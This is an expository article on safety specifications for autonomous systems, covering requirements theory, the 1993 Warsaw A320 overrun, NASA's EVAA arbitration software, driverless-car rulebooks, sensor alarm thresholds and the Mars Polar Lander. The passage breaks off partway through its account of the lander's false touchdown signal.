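# How Designers Specify What an Autonomous System Treats as a Threat and How It Responds

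## What a safety specification contains and how it can miss its purpose

An autonomous system is a machine or program that can make decisions independently of its operator. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) uses the term both for pure software and for systems that act in the physical world, such as driverless cars and drones. Spacecraft are also autonomous systems, as are AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer for a user. Such systems eventually meet danger when no person can step in fast enough. Their designers therefore write a safety specification, a set of instructions that sets out in advance what the system should treat as a threat and how it should respond.

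Designers must settle four questions. First, they must state what the system protects, and in what order when it cannot protect everything. Second, they must define danger as a condition that the system can check for itself. This condition, called the trigger, can produce a false alarm (a response to a danger that is not there) or a miss (no response to a real one). Third, they must choose the response, including a fallback for when the mission can no longer safely continue. A spacecraft may enter safe mode, in which it turns off non-essential equipment and waits for commands, and a driverless car may enter a minimal risk condition, usually a standstill. Fourth, they must decide who has control. Engineers often separate a mission function, which pursues the task, from a safety function, which detects danger and responds to it, and designers must specify when the safety function may override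 the mission function or a human pilot.

Computer scientists have a narrow meaning for the word "safety": nothing bad ever happens while the system runs. Its counterpart is liveness, which means that something good eventually happens. A vehicle that never leaves the garage is perfectly safe in this sense, so most specifications combine the two, and Sogokon and colleagues describe the common pattern as "reach-avoid": get to the target, and stay out of the bad states on the way. The avoiding half can be as short as

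dist(vehicle, obstacle) ≥ d_min at all times,

where d_min is the smallest distance the designers will accept. The formula is exact, but it treats every obstacle alike and leaves open whose safety the distance is supposed to secure.

### The vehicle's survival and the safety of people

In *Design for a Brain* (1952) the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave an early definition of survival that does not depend on the thing being alive. Ashby wanted an objective difference between a live horse and a dead one, beyond the prices they fetch at market, and found it in what he called essential variables. These are the quantities that bear closely on survival and that depend on one another, so that a large change in one sooner or later brings large changes in the rest. A man can lose three inches of hair without harm, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 mm of mercury to 30 soon kills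 him. Survival then means that no essential variable leaves its limits. With variables x₁ to xₙ, and limits aᵢ and bᵢ for each, the condition is

aᵢ ≤ xᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every i and every time t.

The definition applies to machines with little change. For a spacecraft, the list would include battery charge and temperature, and for an aircraft, airspeed and height. But the list doesn't include bystanders, so protecting the vehicle may not protect people. Suppose a delivery drone loses power over a town park and can come down on a lawn where people are sitting or in a pond. The lawn offers the softest landing, while the pond would destroy the drone but hurt nobody. A specification that protects only the drone's own essential variables would direct it to the lawn. Sogokon and colleagues make the related point that avoiding a collision matters much more for an aircraft with people in it than for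 a drone, but that a falling drone can still do damage in a populated area. If designers want the system to protect people, they have to include people in the specification and rank their safety against the vehicle's.

### Requirement, specification and domain assumption

Even a well-chosen ranking takes effect only through sensors and actuators. The clearest account of what can go wrong there comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for. Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, and Pamela Zave, an American computer scientist, developed it in the 1990s. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such basic issues better, and she dates the mature version of their account to their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering".

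The account rests on three terms. A requirement, R, is what the designers want to be true in the world, such as "the vehicle does not hit the ground". A specification, S, is what the system has to do, in terms of things it can sense and control. A domain assumption, K, is a belief about the world that must hold if meeting the specification is to meet the requirement. The relation between them is

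S, K ⊢ R,

which reads "R follows from S and K together". Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E, for environment, where this formula has K, and stresses that the deduction must go through with no further knowledge of the environment. Any fact that the argument needs has to be in K, where somebody can check it.

Jackson gives the example of a lift whose car is required to stop at the floor. The machine cannot directly detect when the car is at the floor, but it has a sensor and a motor switch. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification is therefore to switch the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on, which stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wears until the car travels 10 inches after the motor stops, the car stops 1.75 inches above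 the floor, even though the program has followed its specification.

According to Jackson, a specification must reduce to rules of two forms: "whenever c is true, cause e within time t" and "whenever c is true, do not permit e". The machine must be able to work out c entirely from the history of what it shares with the world, which in practice means its sensor readings and its own commands. It cannot work out "about to hit the ground" directly, so the designers have to substitute something measurable, such as a height and a rate of descent. Each substitution adds an assumption that the measurable condition and the real one are true at the same times. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde treats this as a general pattern for deriving specifications, in which designers replace a condition the machine cannot monitor with one it can, and record the claimed equivalence as a separate statement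 that might be false.

### The Warsaw accident

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. The first officer and one passenger died. The A320 slows down with wheel brakes, thrust reversers on the engines, and ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift. Full spoilers or reverse thrust in flight could make an aircraft crash, so the designers locked these devices until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground.

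- Ground spoilers extend if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels of both main gears turn faster than 72 knots.
- Thrust reversers deploy only if both shock absorbers are compressed.
- Wheel brakes work, in their normal mode, once the wheels of both main gears turn faster than 0.8 times a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.

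The crew could not override the locks on the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency. The locks implemented Jackson's second form of rule: do not permit braking unless the sensors indicate ground.

At Warsaw the pilots expected windshear, a sudden change of wind, and came in about 20 knots fast. They also banked to the right against a crosswind, so the right main gear touched down alone. *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, a synopsis from a research group at the University of Bielefeld, describes a landing that seemed normal and smooth, if somewhat fast, followed by 9 seconds in which none of the braking devices responded. The flight recorder gives the sequence:

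| Seconds after first contact | Distance from start of runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main gear touches down |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Crew select full reverse thrust; nothing happens |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left shock absorber compresses; spoilers and reversers unlock |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully extended |
| about 13 | 1,830 m | 136 knots | Wheel brakes take effect |
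| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | End of runway |

In the formula, R requires that the braking devices never deploy in flight and that they work promptly once the aircraft has landed. S is the list of conditions above. K contains two assumptions. The first, that an aircraft is down if its sensors show weight on both main gears, held. The second was that an aircraft which has landed and needs to stop will almost at once show weight on both main gears, or at least have the wheels on both sides turning fast. This second assumption was false for 9 seconds, during which the aircraft used up 755 metres of runway.

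The aircraft weighed about 58,900 kg. Compressing both shock absorbers took a combined load of at least 12,600 kg, so, leaving the nose wheel aside, the wings could carry no more than about 79% of the weight. Lift grows with the square of airspeed. The aircraft first touched the runway at 151.5 knots, when the recommended minimum was about 130, and the extra speed gives 36% more lift at the same angle to the airflow. The aircraft was also banked, which put the remaining load on one side.

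Experts disagree on which part of K was wrong. Van Lamsweerde reports Jackson's reading, in which the false assumption was that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. Aquaplaning, in which tyres slide on a film of water, breaks that link. This reading doesn't account for the reversers, which did not depend on wheel speed but stayed locked for the same 9 seconds. Clive Leyman, who had worked on the A320's landing gear as a chief engineer at British Aerospace, emphasised lift instead. Ladkin (1996), in *The X-31 and A320 Warsaw Crashes*, summarises Leyman's analysis that at the speeds flown the wings produced too much lift for the shock absorbers to compress, and that the aircraft would probably have overrun the runway even without aquaplaning. The recorder data fit this better, since the left shock absorber compressed only when airspeed had dropped to 136 knots.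 The most visible effect of aquaplaning came at the far end of the runway, where deceleration fell by about 30% over the last 180 metres.

It is less certain that better logic would have saved the aircraft. Once the devices were working, it slowed at roughly 2 m/s². A vehicle at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At first contact, the aircraft was moving at 87.5 m/s and needed about 1,910 metres, with 2,030 left. When the locks opened, it was moving at 79.2 m/s and needed about 1,570 metres, with only 1,275 left. So the delay made it impossible to stop in the remaining distance, when stopping might just have been possible from first contact. But at touchdown speed the aircraft would have covered the spare 120 metres in about a second and a half, and the spoilers alone took 2 seconds to extend fully.

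The Polish authorities gave the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and treated the design only as something that affected what the crew could do. Leyman similarly argued that a system's bad behaviour does not always mean its design is faulty, because users also have to operate it within reasonable limits. His argument has some merit, since the tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots against a limit of 10, and the crew could still have broken off the landing. But Ladkin points out that the handbook allowed the extra 20 knots as a precaution against windshear. Van Lamsweerde calls assumptions about how people will act "expectations" and notes that designers may need procedures to make them come true. At Warsaw, however, pilots who followed the handbook's procedure made it less likely that the weight would settle on the wheels in time.

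A later fix made S depend less on K. A French airworthiness directive, GSAC's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (August 1996), required A320 and A321 operators to adopt a function that partly extends the spoilers when only one main gear is compressed. At Warsaw, the switch on the right gear had closed at first contact. A looser test is also easier to satisfy by mistake, which may be why the extension is only partial.

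### Three sources of mismatch

If S and K entail R but the system still fails to deliver what people needed, then the designers misunderstood R, K was false or became false, or the builders made a machine that does not satisfy S.

Misunderstanding R often begins with a word everyone thinks they understand. Jackson's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. The operators needed to know the valve's position, but the indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved it. Jackson blames the failure to state explicitly what "valve shut" referred to in the physical plant. In other cases there is no single R to understand. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte et al., 2024) describes a car approaching a pedestrian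 crossing. Its passengers may expect it to stop only if a collision is imminent, while pedestrians may expect it to slow down early and respect their right of way. The developers have to choose one behaviour, and some of those affected will think they chose wrongly.

At Warsaw, K was false from the start for a certain kind of landing. An assumption can also be sound when the designers make it and fail later. In January 1995 NASA lost an X-31 research aircraft in California after ice blocked the probe that supplied airspeed data to its flight control computer. Ladkin reports that the team had considered icing but left the probe unheated because they did not intend to fly in icing conditions. Jackson adds that a new system can make its designers' assumptions false by changing the traffic patterns or human habits around it.

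Only the remaining source, a machine that does not satisfy S, is an ordinary bug. Jackson cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose failures he attributes to relatively straightforward programming errors. Engineers can look for such errors by comparing the program with its specification, and Ladkin notes that they can in principle prove that the two agree. Such a proof for the A320's braking software would not have shortened the 9-second delay. No comparable proof exists for the requirements of a system that interacts with the world. Engineers can check that the requirements are consistent, but Ladkin says they have only heuristics for judging whether the requirements cover everything that matters.

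Obstacle analysis, as van Lamsweerde calls it, is one of the more systematic heuristics. The analyst takes each assumption, denies it, and searches for circumstances that would make the denial true. Van Lamsweerde applies it to an automatic handbrake that must release when the driver wants to set off. The designers assume that rising engine speed means the driver has pressed the accelerator. But the air conditioning also raises the engine speed when it starts, so on a hot day the brake might release when the driver doesn't intend to move. The designers can then exclude that case or ask the driver to press a button. The method depends on analysts who know enough about cars to think of the air conditioner, and it gives no assurance against threats that nobody lists.

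## Ranking people, vehicle and mission

As early as 1942, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics ranked people's safety above a machine's survival. Under the third law, a robot must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two laws, which cover human safety and obedience to humans.

Engineers encode such an order in two main ways. Under strict ranking, the system compares its options on the most important aim and considers the next aim only to break ties. Mathematicians call this ordering lexicographic, because dictionaries sort words the same way. Under weighting, the system multiplies each expected harm by a number representing its importance, adds the results for each option and picks the option with the smallest total.

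### A failing drone

Suppose a failing drone can reach either a road or a lake. If it lands on the road, it has a 2% chance of hitting a person but survives the landing. If it ditches in the lake, the chance of hitting a person falls to 0.1%, but the drone sinks. Let the drone be worth 10 units and let W be the weight on hitting a person. The expected harms are

road: 0.02 × W
lake: 0.001 × W + 10

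The lake has the smaller total when 0.019 × W is more than 10, so when W is above about 526. With W at 100, the drone lands on the road (2 for the road, 10.1 for the lake), and with W at 1,000, it ditches in the lake (20 for the road, 11 for the lake). The result also depends on the other terms in the sum. If the drone carries a parcel worth another 10 units, the lake's total at W = 1,000 rises to 21, and the drone lands on the road, which puts people there in more danger than ditching would.

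Strict ranking avoids this. Since 0.1% is less than 2%, the drone ditches, whatever its value or cargo. But it would ditch however small the difference in risk. If the risk on the road were 0.1001%, the owner would lose the drone to reduce the chance of hitting somebody by one in a million. A weighted rule would make that trade only with W above 10 million. Exact ties between estimated risks are rare, so the lower aims would hardly ever affect a decision. Taken literally, strict ranking would keep the drone on the ground, because every flight carries some risk to people.

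A weighted sum orders any two options the same way as a strict ranking once the weights are far enough apart. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024), a method for optimising under strict rankings, relies on this. How far apart the weights must be depends on the options. For the original drone, 526 is enough, but the one-in-a-million case needs 10 million. Strict ranking therefore acts like a weight on people that has no upper limit.

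### NASA's moral compass

NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center in California developed one of the most detailed designs for settling such conflicts in flight, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). This software, intended mainly for aircraft without pilots, extends run-time assurance, in which a simple trusted monitor takes over from a complex function near a danger limit. Auto GCAS does this when it steers F-16 fighters away from the ground. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, EVAA puts protecting people above protecting property, and protecting property above completing the mission.

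Auto GCAS guards against a single danger, but EVAA guards against several and needs a way to choose between them. It works as follows.

1. Each monitor watches one hazard, such as terrain, other aircraft or the edge of the permitted airspace. It predicts where the available escape manoeuvres would take the aircraft and checks them against the threat.
2. When the aircraft comes close to a monitor's safety boundary, the monitor calculates the consequence of being denied control. The weights for this calculation come from a separate, replaceable set of "rules of behavior".
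3. The monitor sends its preferred manoeuvre and the consequence to a central function called the moral compass.
4. The moral compass compares the consequences and gives control to the monitor with the highest.
5. Another component, the coupler, translates the manoeuvre into commands for the autopilot. Once the danger has passed, control returns to the mission function.

Mark Skoog, who led the work at NASA, explained in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that the monitors are separate because a single algorithm covering every hazard would become as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it was supposed to guard. Pilots also divide the job, checking the ground and then the traffic. Hook and Skoog add in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that several simple systems are more robust than one complex system and easier to verify. However, somebody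 has to supply the rules for comparing the separate monitors' outputs.

Suppose an unpiloted drone is about to hit a light aircraft and can avoid it only by flying into a hillside. In *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, Skoog lists the consequence of a midair collision as loss of life and that of a ground collision as loss of property. The traffic monitor would therefore report the higher consequence and take control, and the drone would hit the hill. NASA confirms that EVAA may in some circumstances allow an unpiloted aircraft to be destroyed to avoid a piloted one.

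The compass also uses weights, but it picks the largest single consequence of denial, whereas the drone calculation added up the harms of each option. If the compass's monitors scored the failing drone by probability times weight, a monitor for people would report 0.02 × W and a monitor for the vehicle would report 10. The drone would then ditch with W above 500 instead of 526, because the comparison leaves out the remaining 0.1% risk at the lake. If people swimming there raised that risk to 1.9%, the drone calculation would choose the lake only with W above 10,000, but the compass would still choose it with W at 501.

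### When an escape creates a new danger

The swimmers would need their own monitor, and its response would depend on how the monitors work together. In EVAA's first phase, the monitors did not communicate because Skoog wanted to study how unconnected monitors would interact in flight. In such a design, the second monitor responds only after the first one's manoeuvre has brought the aircraft close to the second danger. That may be too late, or the aircraft may swing back and forth between two escape manoeuvres. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe a similar problem called chattering, in which control switches rapidly between a complex function and its backup.

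In the second phase, Skoog's design added a channel for manoeuvres that a monitor has ruled out, sorted by consequence. In one of NASA's simulator displays, a light aircraft is flying in the Sierra Nevada, and the terrain monitor has found that the aircraft can clear the ground only by turning left. If a traffic monitor then has to choose between left and right, it can use that information to avoid both dangers. The system has to use the ranking to choose what to sacrifice only if no manoeuvre avoids both. The channel still covers only hazards that have a monitor.

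Equipment can also fail during an escape. Hook and Skoog add a second switch so that the safety monitors can keep working in such an emergency. For example, a drone gliding towards a forced landing may still have to avoid another aircraft.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe a draft revision of F3269, an industry standard for run-time assurance from the standards body ASTM International. Under the draft, the safety monitor must send the switch one unambiguous choice. Designers with several monitors must provide clear logic for setting priorities, but the draft doesn't prescribe that logic. Nagarajan and colleagues list arbitration between monitors among the problems that still need research. ASTM (2021) later published a revised edition.

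### What NASA and its successors tested

EVAA's flight tests began in May 2017 on a small drone. In one test, the drone followed a planned route past a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle, and control passed among the route-following function, the airspace monitor and the ground-collision monitor. Skoog lists this as a successfully resolved conflict between monitors but doesn't say how many runs it took or how many failed.

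The team planned to continue the work on the HQ-90, a vertical-takeoff drone weighing about 115 pounds, but the pandemic moved it into simulators. One engineer flew a simulated aircraft from home with a joystick while EVAA, running on its flight hardware, interrupted when it detected a danger. In a later article, NASA reported that EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate far above the standards then under consideration for small drones. Its forced-landing function was as safe as or safer than a human pilot who had the aircraft in sight, at least in rural and wilderness areas. The project's final report, *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), adds that EVAA resolved priority conflicts between simultaneous hazards.

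These are the project's own assessments, and they mostly concern whether the aircraft avoided a collision. A collision rate doesn't measure how often EVAA had to sacrifice one priority to protect another, or whether it sacrificed the right one.

Skoog has since continued the work at Level 5 Autonomy Labs, together with the defence firm Shield AI. In *Resilient Shield*, Logan (2025) reports a November 2025 flight that combined a ground-collision monitor with one that keeps the aircraft clear of traffic. With traffic on the right and terrain also in the way, the aircraft turned left and climbed. This is evidence that two monitors can coordinate in flight, but the aircraft had a safe way out, so the flight did not test what happens when there is none.

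### Rulebooks for driverless cars

A driverless car has to obey many more rules than a drone over open country, and some of them have no obvious order of priority. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. In their method, a rule is a function r that gives each possible outcome x a score. The score r(x) is zero if the outcome complies with the rule and grows as the violation gets worse. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority.

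The scores matter because the car may have to break any of the rules. If a speeding rule gave every violation the same penalty, it wouldn't push a car that had to speed to slow down again soon. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can. They also treat no outcome as infeasible, so the car picks the least terrible option even when every option is terrible.

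Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

In words, x may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. When the designers rank every rule above or below every other, this is the same as strict ranking. But a rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, which makes it a partial order. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that meets an obstacle and has four possible paths:

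| Path | Obstacle blocks it | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Suppose the designers rank avoiding a blockage first and path length last, and put lane keeping and clearance in between without ranking them against each other. Path a is then worse than all the others, and c is better than d because it is shorter, but neither b nor c ranks above the other. Path c is better if the designers rank clearance above lane keeping, and b is better if they do the reverse. In nuTonomy's planning experiments, the car crossed the line to give a stationary vehicle more room when clearance ranked higher, and stayed in its lane when lane keeping did.

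Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019) object in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* that such gaps leave the car's behaviour undefined. They propose arranging desirable properties in ranks, counting how many an action satisfies in each rank and comparing the counts from the top rank down. In their example, one action is safe, avoids deadlock and saves fuel, so its counts are (1, 1, 1). Another is safe, comfortable and courteous, so its counts are (1, 0, 2). The first action is preferred because it has the higher count in the second rank. Any two actions can be compared this way, though some may tie. But the method treats each property as either satisfied or not, so it can't distinguish a slight violation from a severe one.

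The objection applies more to an unfinished rulebook than to a car on the road. Censi and colleagues leave gaps in the ranking on purpose, so that a regulator can fix the important priorities and each manufacturer can settle the rest. Developers add priorities until the order is complete, and the car plans only with the completed order. They can also merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, so a finished rulebook may use strict ranking between levels and weighting within them. nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules in 2019. The team estimated that full coverage of driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups, including rules for rare cases, such as not scaring farm animals.

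### Thresholds and uncertain outcomes

The original rulebooks compare outcomes that are already known, but a car has to choose before it knows what a pedestrian will do. They also inherit the failing drone's problem, in which a trivial gain on the top rule outweighs everything below it. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, addresses both by giving each rule a measure of risk and a threshold. Instead of the raw violation, the system compares the excess

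max(risk − threshold, 0).

Options below the threshold count as tied, and the next rule decides between them. If the designers accept a 0.2% chance of hitting a person, the drone still ditches when landing on the road carries a 2% risk. If that risk is 0.1001%, the drone lands on the road, because both options are acceptable and only the road landing saves the vehicle.

With the lake still at 0.1%, the threshold makes the drone land on a road with a 0.1999% risk but ditch if the road's risk is 0.2001%. A weighted rule would choose the road in the first case only if W were below about 10,000. The threshold therefore brings back a limit on how much the designers will give up for people's safety, although nobody has written that limit down.

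Wongpiromsarn considers a car travelling at 15 metres per second, with a group of people walking on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1% chance that somebody steps into the road whatever the car does, a further 0.9% chance that somebody takes any slowing as an invitation to cross, and a 1% chance that somebody does so only if the car brakes hard. The top rule scores a collision by the square of the car's speed at impact.

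| Action | Chance of collision | Score if it happens | Average score | Effect on lower rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Brake gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Slows traffic slightly |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | – | 0 | Stops traffic, uncomfortable |
| Move 1 metre sideways | 0 | – | 0 | Breaks lane keeping |

Gentle braking makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping going does, so its average score is almost eight times as high, even though it looks cautious. Each of the four actions is still best under some choice of risk measure and threshold. If the designers accept a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps going. If they accept only a smaller chance, it moves sideways if they tolerate a metre's deviation and stops if they don't. If they don't tolerate the deviation, judge collisions by the worst case, and accept a score of 175 but not 225, it brakes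 gently. The order of the rules is the same in all these cases, so a pedestrian who knew only the order could predict little about what the car will do.

The example leaves out oncoming traffic, but in the real incident behind it, a Tesla in Romania hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

Other work in 2026 addresses how to compute the best action. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) applies the same comparison rule to searching for paths. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) works through the rules from the top level down, at each level keeping the control policies that meet the threshold or, if none does, those that come closest. Finding these sets exactly usually takes too long, so the algorithm also calculates a bound on how far its answer may fall short of the best one. Wongpiromsarn proves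 that the bound is valid however early the calculation stops, and demonstrates the method on a simulated motorway merge. The proof requires designers to know how quickly risk can change as the policy changes. In requirements engineering this is called a domain assumption, and the guarantee fails if it is false.

### Who chooses the order

A ranking can settle a moral question without appearing to, and this is the strongest reason to worry about rankings. In one of nuTonomy's experiments, the planner received false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because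 the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the developers ranked collisions that would be the car's fault above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side, which made the impact faster but the other vehicle's fault.

Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that adding up risks can hide a similar choice, because a total doesn't show who bears the danger. They cite an estimate that introducing driverless cars early, when they are only slightly safer than human drivers, would prevent 500,000 deaths over fifty years. Even if the estimate is right, early introduction could move risk from passengers to pedestrians, who never agreed to it. They also describe a car travelling between a small car and a truck. It can protect its own passengers, who would come off worse in a collision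 with the truck, by keeping closer to the small car, or protect the people in the small car by keeping closer to the truck. Market pressure favours the passengers, since surveys find that potential customers want the car to put its occupants first. Menon and Alexander don't say which choice is right, but they want developers to state their ethical position openly and document how the design follows from it.

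Skoog thinks the architecture should leave such choices to a regulator, or whoever has authority over the area, who supplies the rules of behavior. EVAA "does not dictate what that weighting should be", he told Aviation Week. The interviewer suggested that a drone flying from open country into Tulsa could switch to the city's own rules on noise and privacy. Censi and colleagues similarly think that national or global regulation, rather than engineers, should set driverless cars' priorities concerning safety and liability, after public debate.

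This is a good answer to who should set the weights, and replaceable rules make them easier to inspect and change. But EVAA's designers still made some moral choices that would remain even if a regulator replaced every weight. They chose which hazards get a monitor, and they decided that every harm can be placed on one scale and that the largest single consequence should take priority.

Developers could also try to learn the order from the public. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for driverless cars, presents its own rankings only as baselines, because different situations call for different priorities. It includes an algorithm that swaps the priorities of groups of rules to match people's judgements of sample journeys as closely as it can. The order then depends on who does the judging, and Wongpiromsarn points to evidence that people disagree about the best way to drive. Someone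 still has to choose whose judgements to use, and the draft aviation standard leaves that choice to the designer.

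## Detecting danger from sensor readings

A ranking of people, vehicle and mission affects the response only after the system detects a danger. With the simplest trigger, the system responds when a sensor reading stays beyond a limit for long enough. Spacecraft depend on such triggers because help from Earth can arrive too late. When Cassini orbited Saturn, its signals took more than an hour to reach Earth. If a valve had failed to close, the pressure in a fuel tank could have become catastrophic before anyone on the ground saw an abnormal reading.

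The example comes from Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, which describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) design these triggers. Their monitors use some or all of the following.

1. A limit. The monitor compares a measurement with a preset value.
2. A persistence counter. The monitor counts consecutive readings beyond the limit and requests a response only when the count reaches a preset number. This filters out brief disturbances and can give another monitor time to find the fault first.
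3. A cross-check. The monitor looks for sensors that have failed and ignores them.
4. Escalation. If a mild response doesn't solve the problem, the system tries a stronger one.

Cassini detected a loss of contact with Earth using a countdown timer that restarted, usually from several days, whenever the spacecraft received a command. If the timer reached zero, the software treated the silence as a sign of an onboard failure. It put the spacecraft into safe mode and waited 15 hours for the ground team to make contact. It then switched to backup radio units in stages, with waits of five to seven hours, and finally to the backup main computer. The cycle repeated until a command got through. JPL's other responses switch themselves off after their last step so that a false alarm cannot keep triggering them forever.

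### Where to set the limit

A limit that catches more real dangers usually also causes more false alarms. The right balance depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability, given the readings, that the danger is real. Let C be the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from a miss. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because it is a mistake only if there is no danger. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Responding is therefore better when

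pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L).

If a false alarm loses a day of observations worth 1 unit, and a miss loses the spacecraft, worth 999, the threshold is a 0.1% probability of danger, so the spacecraft should respond even to alarms that are almost certainly false. The formula assumes that the response works and causes no loss of its own when the danger is real. If responding causes a loss C whether or not the danger is real, the threshold becomes C/L, where L is the loss from a miss. This is almost the same when L is much larger than C.

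Designers must still convert this probability into a limit on the reading. Suppose temperature readings average 20°C for a healthy battery and 30°C for a failing one, both with a standard deviation of 2°C, and one battery in a thousand is failing. A reading of 25°C is equally likely from either kind, so it leaves p at 0.1%, but p rises quickly as readings go above 25°C.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold for p | Limit | Healthy batteries that set off the alarm | Failing batteries missed |
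|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 times a false alarm | 0.1% | 25.0°C | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Same as a false alarm | 50% | 27.8°C | 0.005% | 13% |

The two rows have the same sensor and battery and differ only in the costs, so engineers cannot choose a limit from the sensor's accuracy alone.

### Repeated readings and several sensors

Suppose a sensor gives one reading a second, and 1% of its readings falsely indicate danger. A trigger that responds to a single reading would produce about 864 false alarms from a day's 86,400 readings. If the trigger requires three readings in a row to indicate danger, and the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm starting at any given second is 0.01³, or one in a million. That gives about one false alarm every 11 or 12 days.

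A drone sinking at 5 metres per second loses 10 metres of altitude if its system waits two seconds after the first bad reading before responding. This is one reason why systems such as Auto GCAS predict the aircraft's path instead of waiting for a reading to cross a limit.

The threshold formula can be used to work out how many bad readings the system should require before responding. Suppose the danger has a one-in-a-million chance of being present at any given moment, and the sensor always registers it. One bad reading then raises p to only 0.01%, two to 1%, three to 50% and four to 99%. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, two readings are enough. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10% and the system should wait for a third reading.

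These figures depend heavily on the assumption that spurious readings occur independently. Suppose that 1% of readings are still spurious, but each spurious reading has a 50% chance of being followed by another. Runs of three or more spurious readings would then occur about 108 times a day, compared with 0.09 before. If the sensor sticks at a spurious value, requiring more consecutive readings will not prevent a false alarm.

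Using several sensors can reduce false alarms without the delay, depending on how the system combines their readings. The next table assumes three sensors with independent errors, each with a 1% chance of a spurious reading and a 1% chance of missing a real danger.

| Rule for responding | False alarms a day | Chance of missing a real danger on one reading |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 864 | 1% |
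| Any of three | 2,566 | 0.0001% |
| Two of three | 26 | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.09 | 3% |

The two-of-three vote is better than a single sensor on both counts, which explains its popularity, but it requires three sensors, which add weight and cost. McDonald and Lightsey say in *Fault Management in Small Satellites* that designers of small satellites have often removed redundant parts to save space and money. Three sensors also give less protection than the table shows if the same rain, dust or software error can mislead all of them.

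None of this helps if the sensor measures the wrong thing. When astronauts on the space shuttle released the Magellan probe, they watched its solar panels unfold, but a small switch failed to signal that the panels had latched. NASA's *Magellan In-Flight Solar Array Deployment Indication* (1993) concludes that a sensor should measure the function engineers care about, not just a related one. Magellan's faulty signal did little harm because the astronauts could see the panels, but in the following cases, false signals went straight to software that could act on them.

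### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It stopped transmitting before entering the atmosphere, as planned, but NASA never regained contact. In its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the JPL Special Review Board concluded that the lander was probably lost because its software shut down the descent engines too early.

Each of Mars Polar Lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software therefore shut them down as soon as any leg registered contact on two consecutive readings, 10 milliseconds apart. It was supposed to use the sensor readings only below 40 metres. The JPL Special Review Board concluded that the lander was probably lost because the software shut the engines down too early, in response to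 a false touchdown signal.

1. At about 1,500 metres, the legs unfolded. The movement made at least one sensor register contact for a fraction of a second.
2. The signal lasted for two readings, so the software set a flag for that leg to "true". Nothing set the flag back to "false" when the signal ended.
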